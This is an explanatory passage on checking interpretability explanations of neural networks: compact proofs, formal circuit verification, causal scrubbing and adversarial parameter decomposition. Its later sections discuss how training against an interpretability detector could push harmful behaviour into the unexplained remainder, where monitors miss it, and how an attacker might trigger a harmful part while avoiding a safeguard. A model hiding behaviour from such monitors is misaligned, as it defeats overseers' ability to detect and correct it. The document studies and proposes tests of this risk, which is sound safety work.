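The measurements described so far come from inputs that somebody chose or sampled, whereas a proof has to cover every input in a stated set. The most direct proof runs the network on all of them, but this soon becomes impossible because each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by the vocabulary size. A proof that takes less work has to use some knowledge of how the network operates.

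In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation of a model can reduce the work of proving a bound on its performance, and how much the unexplained remainder weakens that bound.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A compact proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number b from a network's weights. The argument, which Gross and colleagues wrote on paper, proves that b is never higher than the network's true average score, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's average score. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

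A program that always prints 0 satisfies this definition, but its bound is vacuous. Brute force, which runs the network on every input, gives the exact score but takes the most computation. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross, who led the work, described a compromise that runs the network on half the inputs and counts the other half as failures. This certifies at most 50% accuracy with half the computation, and it requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it gives a better trade-off between computation and the tightness of the bound.

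To prove a worst-case bound, the program calculates what the explained parts do and makes the worst possible assumption about everything else. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The program sets an unexplained activation to whichever of its possible values most favors a wrong answer, rather than to zero or its average. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the real value.

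Finding the most damaging value separately for each input would take as long as brute force. The program therefore handles inputs in large groups and makes one worst-case assumption per group. The resulting bound is valid but looser, because the program may combine the worst value from one input with the worst value from another, even if the two could never occur together.

A mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the actual weights. If a researcher describes a large component as negligible, the program measures a large error term and the bound falls.

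### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check by brute force. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of them.

Information can take three paths through such a model:

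- The query–key (QK) circuit determines how much attention the model pays to each number when it processes the last one.
- The output–value (OV) circuit determines how the numbers that receive attention change the scores of the 64 possible answers.
- The direct path carries the last number straight to the output, bypassing the attention head.

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. Any such table is a sum of patterns, each a table whose rows are all multiples of a single row. A pattern's singular value measures its strength, and a table with only one pattern has rank one. In these models, the strongest pattern has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13, a ratio of roughly 620, so the table is very close to rank one.

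In the dominant pattern, attention hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with the size of the number receiving it. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number that is higher by 3 gets about 40 times as much. The OV circuit then copies whatever receives the attention. It is reliable for numbers above about 6, and only around one sequence in 7,000 has no number above 6.

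The direct path and the effects of a number's position are small. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. In ordinary interpretability work, that would be good evidence that the positional part can be ignored, but a proof still has to allow for its worst possible effect on any input.

### What each proof assumes

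The 102 proof strategies consist of brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof that needs less computation. The names describe how the computation grows with vocabulary size.

The cubic proof relies on the separation into paths and on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more damage than the worst of them alone. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, the proof considers simplified versions that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 30, and use at most one other number. Two of these are 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the model is right on all the simplified versions, it is right on the original. The same few simplified sequences cover a huge number of originals, and the proof saves more work by assuming the most damaging order of the numbers.

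Sub-cubic proofs can't examine every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that attention rises with size to treat all numbers far enough below the largest as interchangeable, and assume the most damaging one is present. If the next-largest number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as a failure. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as failures. Sub-cubic proofs may also use the direct path's most damaging contribution over all possible last numbers, instead of its contribution for the actual last number. Some variants also replace a table with a low-rank approximation plus a bound on the error.

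These are the averages over all 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention errors bounded matrix by matrix | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path bounded only by singular values | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 2¹³ |

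The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Cutting the operations by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points. The proof in the last row certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although it concerns the same models and takes about as many operations as the best sub-cubic proof.

The saving in computation is much greater for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is around 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

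For a safety argument, it matters which inputs a proof leaves out. A certified accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the models fail on only around 13,000. The guarantee holds for every covered input, but an attacker who can choose any input can use only uncovered ones, so the certified accuracy against that attacker is zero. The proofs identify the covered inputs, so a developer could in principle restrict the system to those. Gross told Filan that it is also easy to give rare, dangerous cases more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the bounds may get much worse.

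### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the model each proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values someone would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure the proof uses is correct. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers contributes 128.

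Brute force treats the whole model as a black box with 64⁴ possible inputs and 64 output scores for each, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof divides the model into three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 positional tables, which contain 12,800 values in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of 2. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports their view that a proof can be short only if it uses some understanding of the model.

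However, unexplained dimensionality doesn't measure the size of the remainder. The proof that bounds attention errors matrix by matrix leaves half as many dimensions unexplained as the best sub-cubic proof, but certifies less than half the accuracy. An explanation can account for nearly all the values in a model and still leave an error term that is too large or too hard to bound.

An explanation's accuracy matters separately from its simplicity. Among proofs that approximate the attention table by a rank-one table, certified accuracy tended to be higher for models whose tables were closer to rank one. For one group of these proofs, a linear fit on the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

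### How one structural fact tightens a bound

The mean-plus-difference trick raises the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation. It uses only the fact that some quantity in the model hardly depends on one of its inputs.

Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two contributions, f and g. Both depend on y, while f also depends on x and g also depends on z:

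| y | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | Average of f | g when z = 1 | g when z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 2 | 3 |

Checking all twelve combinations shows that the lead is never below 11. But with 64 possible values for each variable, there would be 262,144 combinations, so we would have to examine f and g separately. Adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives a valid lower bound of 0 + 2 = 2, but it is much too low because the smallest f occurs when y is 1 and the smallest g when y is 3, and y can't be both.

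We can get a better bound because f depends mostly on y and only slightly on x. First, we replace f by its average for each y and add the smallest g in the same row. The smallest of the three totals (12.5, 11.5 and 12.5) is 11.5. We then subtract the most that f falls below its average, which is 1.5 (when y is 3 and x is 1). The new bound is 11.5 − 1.5 = 10, close to the true minimum of 11. If other unexplained terms could reduce the lead by up to 5, a bound of 10 would still guarantee the right answer, whereas a bound of 2 would not.

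With 64 values per variable, this takes two tables of 4,096 entries instead of 262,144 combinations. The result is valid even if f depends strongly on x, but the amount to subtract would then be large and the trick could make the bound worse.

### Why small errors add up to a vacuous bound

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. It appears even inside the single attention head of their small models.

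The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them out takes more computation than any other step in checking the scores, so Gross and colleagues tried to avoid it. They removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and handled those exactly. The remainder of each matrix looked like random noise. They then needed to know how much more the product of the four remainders could add to one number's attention score than to another's.

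For the model they studied most closely, the true answer is 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the error amounts to about a quarter of one step and is practically harmless. The cheaper ways of bounding it gave much larger figures:

| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers and measure | 1.85 | 0.3 |
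| Multiply some of them and assume the worst about the rest | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Combine the largest singular value of each | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Combine a cruder measure of each matrix's size (the Frobenius norm) | 2,732 | 391 |

The largest and smallest possible inputs are 63 steps apart, so a bound of 391 steps rules out nothing. A bound of 14 steps is useful only when the largest number is well above the others. The largest number exceeds the second largest by at least 14 in about 39% of sequences, which is consistent with this method's certified accuracy of 0.316.

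The gap is so wide because each entry of the matrix product sums over three shared dimensions of size 32, which gives 32³, or 32,768, terms. As with many small couplings, the total depends on the signs of the terms. It is typically about 181 times the size of one term if the signs are effectively random, but 32,768 times if they all agree. To rule out the larger total, a proof must show why the signs don't all agree. Multiplying the matrices out would show this, but it wouldn't save any computation.

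Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases "there is no short human-interpretable description" of why such errors don't compound. The errors' signs may cancel only because of the particular numbers in the weights, in which case the only way to prove it would be to do the whole calculation. They point out that Hänni and colleagues' results on error correction apply even to randomly initialized networks, where nothing has selected for a structure that a person could describe. If this conjecture is right, many networks have no proof that is both short and tight, and better tools for finding proofs would not help.

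One layer of four matrices is also a relatively easy case. Gross told Filan that multiplying matrices out is feasible even in large networks if nothing nonlinear lies between them. With nonlinear functions in between, one also has to consider all the ways they might switch on and off together, which becomes equivalent to running the network on every input. The layer-by-layer bound also grows exponentially with the number of layers.

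The same difficulty arises when a good explanation is defined by checking each part separately. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require an explanation to reproduce the function of every part to within a set tolerance. They argue that reproducing the individual mechanisms also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when each part is reproduced exactly, but any tolerance above zero also requires a bound on how the errors combine. Finding one can be hard even for four matrices, as the attention scores show.

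Gross sees no fundamental barrier yet, and suggested two remedies to Filan. The first is to train the network a little more so that noise that does nothing useful shrinks towards zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list a forthcoming paper on this approach, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross. The second is to arrange the network's directions in a systematic pattern, so that a general formula could bound all their overlaps at once. This is for noise that can't simply be removed because it comes from other circuits doing useful work. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this means checking every pair. Both remedies change the network, so a developer would have to deploy the modified version for the proof to apply. The alternative is to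 accept something weaker than a proof, such as a heuristic argument.

### Other networks and explanations

Gross and colleagues' models have no MLP blocks, which contain most of the nonlinear computation in a language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to a small network that has an MLP and performs modular addition, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had described the network's algorithm but either treated the MLP as a black box or described it only by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. The paper explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral.

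In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research teams had studied networks trained on this kind of task and reached different conclusions about how they worked.

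Wu and colleagues' program constructs an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it then calculates the right answer's lead in the idealized network and the largest possible difference between the idealized and real networks' scores. If the lead is greater than the difference, the real network must be right. According to their explanation, the idealized network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives the lead for every input.

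The program certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks differed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the expected neurons. Among the 55 networks without such visible differences, the average bound was 91.7%. A program based on one of the earlier explanations certified 0% for every network.

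Wu and colleagues also repeated the ablation-style tests that had seemed to support that earlier explanation. The tests gave results in the same direction on a network for which the explanation could not be true. A tight proof is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than passing such tests. But a vacuous bound doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the researchers may simply have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they wrote the program. The proof was modestly faster than brute force, taking 0.75 seconds instead of 2.2.

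Gross also described to Filan a plan for turning learned features into proofs almost automatically. It uses a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the activations of all layers together. The proof starts from the accuracy the network would have if the crosscoder's reconstruction were perfect, then bounds the effect of the reconstruction error. Doing this separately for each input would save no compute, so the proof works feature by feature and adds up the errors. This is valid only if the interactions between features are also bounded. Checking every pair of features takes roughly one run of the network per pair, or tens of trillions of runs for a dictionary of 10 million features. Skipping the pairs takes less compute, but if 100 features are active at once, the bound must allow for 99 full-sized errors on each.

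### Circuits with provable guarantees

Compact proofs certify that a network is accurate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead certifies that a circuit agrees with the network it came from, which directly bounds the remainder.

Ordinary faithfulness tests compare a circuit with the network only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues extend the comparison to continuous regions, and offer two kinds of guarantee:

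- **Input robustness.** Choose some reference inputs, a radius around each and a tolerance δ. For every input within the radius of a reference input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ, with the rest of the network fixed at chosen values.
- **Patching robustness.** Keep the reference inputs fixed and let the rest of the network take any activations that it could have on inputs from a stated region. The circuit's output still differs from the network's by at most δ.

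The result of an ablation depends on how a part is turned off. Patching robustness addresses this problem by covering all the activations that the rest of the network could reach from the region.

To obtain these guarantees, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network to form one larger network. They then use an existing verification program, α-β-CROWN, to check whether any allowed input can make the two outputs differ by more than δ. Such programs track the range of values each neuron could take. To save time, they often use ranges wider than necessary, so they may fail to certify a circuit that does agree with the network.

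A circuit should also be small, and there are several ways to define "small". Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit that combines its components' outputs with "exclusive or", so two identical signals cancel. One component computes the right answer, and two others compute the same irrelevant signal. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so all three seem necessary. But removing both irrelevant components leaves a single component that works perfectly. Tests that remove one component at a time can therefore overstate how much of a network a behaviour needs.

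The number of verifier calls grows with the square of the number of components when the goal is a circuit from which no single component can be removed. The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 286,000 neurons per token, so finding such a circuit could take around 80 billion calls, each on a network far larger than today's verifiers can handle.

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on vision models that are standard in verification research and far smaller than current language models. Tiny changes to the input could break circuits selected by sampling, while the new circuits came with guarantees against such changes. These guarantees apply only near the reference inputs or within the stated region of activations. A small region makes sense for images, because slightly changing every pixel leaves the content the same. A useful region is harder to choose for text, because replacing one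 word can move the input a long way, and two sentences with the same meaning may be far apart.

### The distance from frontier models

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters each. Qwen3-32B, the open model in Cammarata's audit of neurons, has nearly 4 million times as many. It also has many layers, MLP blocks and normalization steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a way of judging explanations, but say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models with noise from superposition. Gross and colleagues argue that much of this problem is about interpretability, because researchers can't write a compact proof about a model that they don't understand well.

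Besides the gap in scale, Gross and colleagues' argument treats weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. They expect existing methods to be able to handle the difference, but they did not do so. This is a minor omission in a scientific paper, but a proof about a deployed system has to account for rounding.

A proof also covers only properties that someone has specified formally. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" and "never gives this token a probability above 1% on any input of up to 1,000 tokens" have exact definitions, but "never deceives the user" and "never helps someone build a weapon" don't. A developer could train a second network to score outputs for harmfulness, and try to prove that the score always stays below a threshold. The theorem would then be about the second network's scores, so it would still allow any harmful output that the second network mistakenly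 scored below the threshold.

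## Searching for harmful combinations of supposedly inactive parts

A researcher who can't prove a limit on the remainder's effect can search for the worst case instead. Explanations usually name the parts that matter on a given input and treat the rest as inactive. The obvious test is to remove all the supposedly inactive parts at once and see whether the output changes, but this tries only one of an enormous number of combinations.

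### Parts that cancel and parts that replace each other

Suppose a network gives an answer a score of 4, with part A adding 5 to the score and part B subtracting 5. In another network with the same score, parts C and D duplicate each other, so the score falls to −1 only if both are missing.

| Removed | Network with A and B | Network with C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A or C only | −1 | 4 |
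| B or D only | 9 | 4 |
| Both parts | 4 | −1 |

Removing A and B together leaves the score at 4, although removing either one alone changes it by 5. A researcher who tries only the joint removal will therefore conclude that neither part matters. Removing parts one at a time would catch this pair but miss C and D. A test has to cover every combination to catch both kinds of pair.

A cancellation can also fail when the input changes. Suppose A raises the score for a harmful answer by 5, and B, a safeguard, lowers it by 5. An explanation could leave out both and still match the model's output on every ordinary prompt. If an attacker finds a wording that activates A but not B, the score rises by 5, and no one could have predicted this from the explanation.

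A set of 300 supposedly inactive parts has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, not counting partial removals. That is too many to test, so researchers have to sample combinations at random or search for harmful ones.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced an influential random test. Redwood wanted a standard way to score explanations because researchers had been improvising a different check for each result.

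The researcher first states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what property of the input each one represents. The algorithm then replaces activations with ones recorded on other, randomly chosen inputs, in every way that the explanation permits. For example, if a part supposedly represents whether the first number is greater than 3, its replacement must come from an input with the same answer, while the replacement for a supposedly irrelevant part can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same.

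Redwood Research preferred this to setting activations to zero or to their average because the replacements are values the network really produces. The team tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. With all three claims included, the scrubbed model kept 72% of its performance, on a scale where 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. For a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, a simple account of the mechanism recovered 35% and a more complicated one 86%.

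A pair like A and B can pass this test because the algorithm takes from a single random input all the irrelevant activations that feed into the same later step. If A and B cancel on every input in the dataset, they also cancel on that one, perhaps at +3 and −3 instead of +5 and −5.

Redwood Research described other ways for a false explanation to get a good score. One involves errors that are correlated in the real network. Suppose two errors are always equal and each has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the test draws them from two different inputs, they become independent, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed network is then more accurate than it should be, which can hide the damage caused by leaving something out of the explanation.

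The team suggested letting an adversary add details to the explanation wherever they would change the score most, so that it could point out anything important the explanation had omitted. One of the researchers later admitted being confused about what the percentages meant, and wrote that the method's negative results had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

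Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, included an adversary in the process of finding the parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces and a leftover term:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix that projects the incoming activation onto one direction, vᵢ, and writes the result along another, uᵢ. The weight matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The leftover Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the pieces. Training keeps Δ small, and the method always treats it as inactive.

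A separate network predicts the importance g of each piece on each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The pieces are then multiplied by masks:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1 and stays fully on. A piece with importance 0.2 can have any mask from 0.2 to 1, and a piece with importance 0 can be fully on, fully off or anything in between. The decomposition is good if the network's output stays nearly the same for every choice of the r's. This is the any-combination test, with partial removals included.

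Nobody can try every choice of r. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had introduced the same condition and approximated it by choosing each r at random. That worked on toy models, but random choices can miss the worst case by a wide margin. Suppose 200 pieces have importance 0, and 100 of them each add 0.1 to a score while the other 100 each subtract 0.1. The total is 0 when all of them are on or all are off, and random choices of r typically give a total about 0.4 away from 0. Turning on only the positive pieces gives 10, which random choices would practically never produce.

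VPD looks for such combinations by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original's, then moves every r slightly in the direction that increases the divergence. It resets any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1, and repeats. The search may miss a worse combination, so it can only underestimate the damage, whereas pessimal ablation can only overestimate it.

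During training, the method adjusts the pieces and the importance predictions so that the output is preserved under both random and adversarial masks. It also penalizes high importance, since otherwise it could meet this goal by rating every piece as necessary. The weights of the network under study never change.

Without the adversary, a useless decomposition could get a perfect score. For each training text, one could invent a piece that reproduces the network's output on that text, and call it important only there. Keeping only the important pieces would then give perfect results, even though the pieces are just a lookup table and don't explain how the network works. This decomposition fails as soon as the test also switches on some of the pieces for other texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't train directly for good scores with only the important pieces on, because they could easily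 get almost perfect scores that way.

The any-combination condition also makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow pieces. The decomposition used about the same number of pieces as the number available went from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features as they got wider.

### Results on a small language model

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero on each token.

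The importance predictor's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it describes. Anyone who relies on the short list of 205 pieces also relies on this predictor, which nobody has explained.

The team measured the loss with Δ removed and the pieces masked in different ways. They also converted each loss to pretraining compute recovered, the share of the model's training after which it had reached the same loss:

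| Pieces left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing Δ alone degrades the model as much as cutting its training compute by 18%, even though the method trains Δ to be small and unimportant. Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss by 0.23 to 0.31, so the supposedly inactive pieces matter when they are all removed together. This is still respectable by the field's standards. When an SAE replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

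For the adversarial test, the team searched for damaging masks on batches of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model would write typically become about 2.3 times less likely. At 3.84, they become about 46 times less likely. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than uniform guessing, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

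All this damage comes from changing only Δ and pieces that the method treats as at least partly removable, so the remainder can be harmful in some combinations. The size of the worst case is unknown, because the divergence was still rising at 320 steps and Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive.

Stopping after 20 steps would have given a figure almost fifty times lower than the one at 320. A reviewer told that an attack on the explanation found little damage should therefore ask how the damage changed as the search got longer. Even if the damage levels off, that level is not an upper bound, because gradient ascent can get stuck at a combination that does more damage than its neighbours but far less than the worst one. Bushnaq and colleagues save time in training by continuing the same attack from batch to batch. They were concerned that the decomposition might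 learn to trap that attack in a similar way without becoming more robust, so they start a new attack for each batch when they evaluate the result.

### Small circuits under attack

One of the case studies in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows what can go wrong with a neat explanation. In the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, once without an adversary and once with one. The search without an adversary found six pieces, and the search with one found 150:

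| Masks on the other pieces | Probability of "her", six pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces have plausible roles. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two mark "lost" as a verb that often comes before a pronoun. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". After an ordinary ablation test, researchers would probably have accepted them as the circuit for this behaviour.

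But they don't hold back the parts of the model that favour other words. With those parts off, the probability of "her" is well above the original 0.586. An explanation that performs better than the network has probably left out something that works against the behaviour. In a safety argument, such an explanation could lead people to overestimate a safeguard by omitting whatever weakens it.

A second case study allows a check against the original model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's attention-output pieces in layer 1 from the original model cuts this to 0.015, so they are necessary. Removing them from the circuit with all the inactive pieces off left the probability at about 1, but under adversarial masks the same removal cut it to about 0.02. Only the adversarial test correctly showed that the pieces are necessary.

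Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, for example, may well be sound, but their faithfulness test can't rule out cancellations among the ablated neurons.

### How much robustness to demand

The attack reaches a divergence of 40 by changing the language model's weights. In the deployed model every piece is always fully on, so this result doesn't mean that somebody could write a text that makes the model behave this way.

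Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. In a network that computes in superposition, the noise from circuits not in use is harmless as long as its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, as in the example with 200 pieces. An unrestricted attack can remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, creating a state the network may never enter on its own. To survive this attack, an explanation would have to list all 200 pieces as important, so it would no longer be a short description of what the network is using.

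They therefore want the attack to find systematic flaws rather than exploit noise in individual texts, so their evaluation uses the same r's for every text in a batch. A combination that exploits noise in one text is unlikely to do much harm in the other 127.

The damaging results in the table come from this restricted attack, so noise on single texts can't be the whole explanation. But the attack can adjust tens of thousands of r's, so it might still have adapted to the particular batch. Applying the same r's to new texts could test this, since damage should mostly disappear if it came from noise but carry over if it came from a systematic flaw.

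Some of the damage may also come from dividing the network into pieces that are too small. If two rank-one pieces belong to a single mechanism, an attack can remove one and keep the other, even though they would belong together in any sensible explanation. Pieces can be grouped into larger components only after training, so the attack treats them as independent.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting from which combinations someone would want to remove in practice, and on which texts. For example, a developer might remove the pieces that matter in biology texts and hope that the model still works normally on other texts. For this purpose, harmful combinations only need to be so rare that the developer is unlikely to choose one by accident. They also think a decomposition could be much more robust than their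 current one.

This standard is reasonable for editing a model, where the person choosing the masks wants the model to keep working, but it is too weak for a safety argument about attackers, who look for rare combinations on purpose. Attackers who can only write prompts don't control the masks, however, so the safety argument requires knowing which combinations of activity a prompt can produce.

Masks can switch off a safeguard in a way that no text can, but they can only reduce the contribution a piece already makes. A new text can make the piece contribute far more than it did on the test texts, or reverse the sign of its contribution. So even if a search found the worst possible masks and they were harmless, this wouldn't limit the effect of a new text.

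The mask attack is still useful for deciding where to look. If switching off a few pieces makes a harmful answer likely, a researcher can search for a text that has the same effect on those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest focusing the attack on combinations of pieces that are important together on other texts, which would make it more realistic because the network uses those combinations somewhere. The patching guarantee from Hadad and colleagues is stricter because it covers all reachable activations, but so far it works only for small networks.

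### Whether training moves computation into the remainder

So far, the adversary has been a search algorithm run by the researcher. The essay *Lurking in the Noise* argues that the network's training is an adversary too. It imagines a biologist who can explain 90% of the variation in how much protein a bacterium makes and dismisses the rest as noise. None of the known proteins work above 40 °C, so the biologist tries to sterilize everything by heating it to that temperature. The bacterium survives because a folded strand of RNA opens in the heat and triggers the production of protective proteins. RNA folding also caused the unexplained 10% of the variation.

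The essay's main point is that "noise exists in the map, not the territory". Evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the parts the biologist's model left out, and training similarly shapes the whole network.

There is good evidence that the remainder contributes to the model's performance. Removing the reconstruction error from the circuits in Pythia-70M severely disrupted the model, and removing Δ in VPD loses 18% of the compute. Turner and colleagues' small transformer is a counterexample to the essay's further suggestion that training will arrange features so that even their interference is beneficial. Its link from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm, yet training did not remove it. Training seems to leave a lot of accidental structure in place as long as the effect on the loss is small.

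Useful computation isn't necessarily dangerous either. Training favours whatever improves the training score, so it will put harmful computation into the remainder only if that computation improves the score or comes along with something that does. The essay compares a sufficiently smart model to a pathogen and describes every part of it as optimized to kill people. A commenter objected that pathogens evolve to spread, not to kill their hosts, and the same objection applies to neural networks.

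The argument for searching the remainder is stronger when developers train a network to reduce the harmful behaviour that their interpretability tool detects. Suppose the behaviour earns a reward of 1 at full strength, with 0.8 coming from the explained part of the network and 0.2 from the remainder. If the developers add a penalty of 2 per unit of detected behaviour, the network's score is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Removing the detected share raises the score to 0.2, but moving it into the remainder raises the score to 1, because the behaviour continues at full strength and the tool no longer detects it.

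Training therefore favours moving the behaviour over removing it, but only if the behaviour still earns a reward and the network can learn to do it another way. If the developers stop rewarding the behaviour, or penalize it wherever it occurs, moving it has no advantage. A very small remainder may also not have room for the computation.

*Lurking in the Noise* reports no experiment showing that this happens. The closest evidence in the work described so far is indirect. Most of the forgetting methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed only to hide the knowledge, but the developers who used them were trying to remove knowledge, not to get a good result from an interpretability tool. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that it would be easy to get almost perfect scores by training on them, which is the same kind of pressure, but on the explanation instead of the network.

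Researchers could test the argument directly by training two copies of a network that shows some harmful behaviour. They would train one copy with a penalty on the features that an SAE associates with the behaviour, and the other for just as long with a penalty on unrelated features. They would then measure how much of the behaviour comes from the SAE's features and how much from its reconstruction error. If the features' share in the first copy fell from 8 points to 0 while the error's share rose from 2 to 10, the behaviour would have moved into the error. If the error's share stayed at 2 or fell, and equally thorough searches found no more harmful combinations in the first copy than in the second, that would count against the argument.

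The researchers would have to decide in advance how thorough the search should be and what increase would count as a positive result. Otherwise, anyone who believes the argument could dismiss every negative result by saying the behaviour had moved somewhere the search didn't reach.

Until somebody runs such tests, developers can take two easy precautions. They can keep the explanation they use for the safety argument out of training, which is close to the essay's advice to use interpretability only as a check. They can also remeasure the remainder after any further training, because a bound on the old network's remainder doesn't apply to the new one.

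## Estimating the risk from samples and independence assumptions

A proof about a large network may give a bound too loose to use, and a search that finds nothing harmful may have been too short. Sampling supports weaker claims than a worst-case bound, but researchers can use it on networks of any size.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher who sees n clean trials can rule out any p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that survives satisfies

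(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

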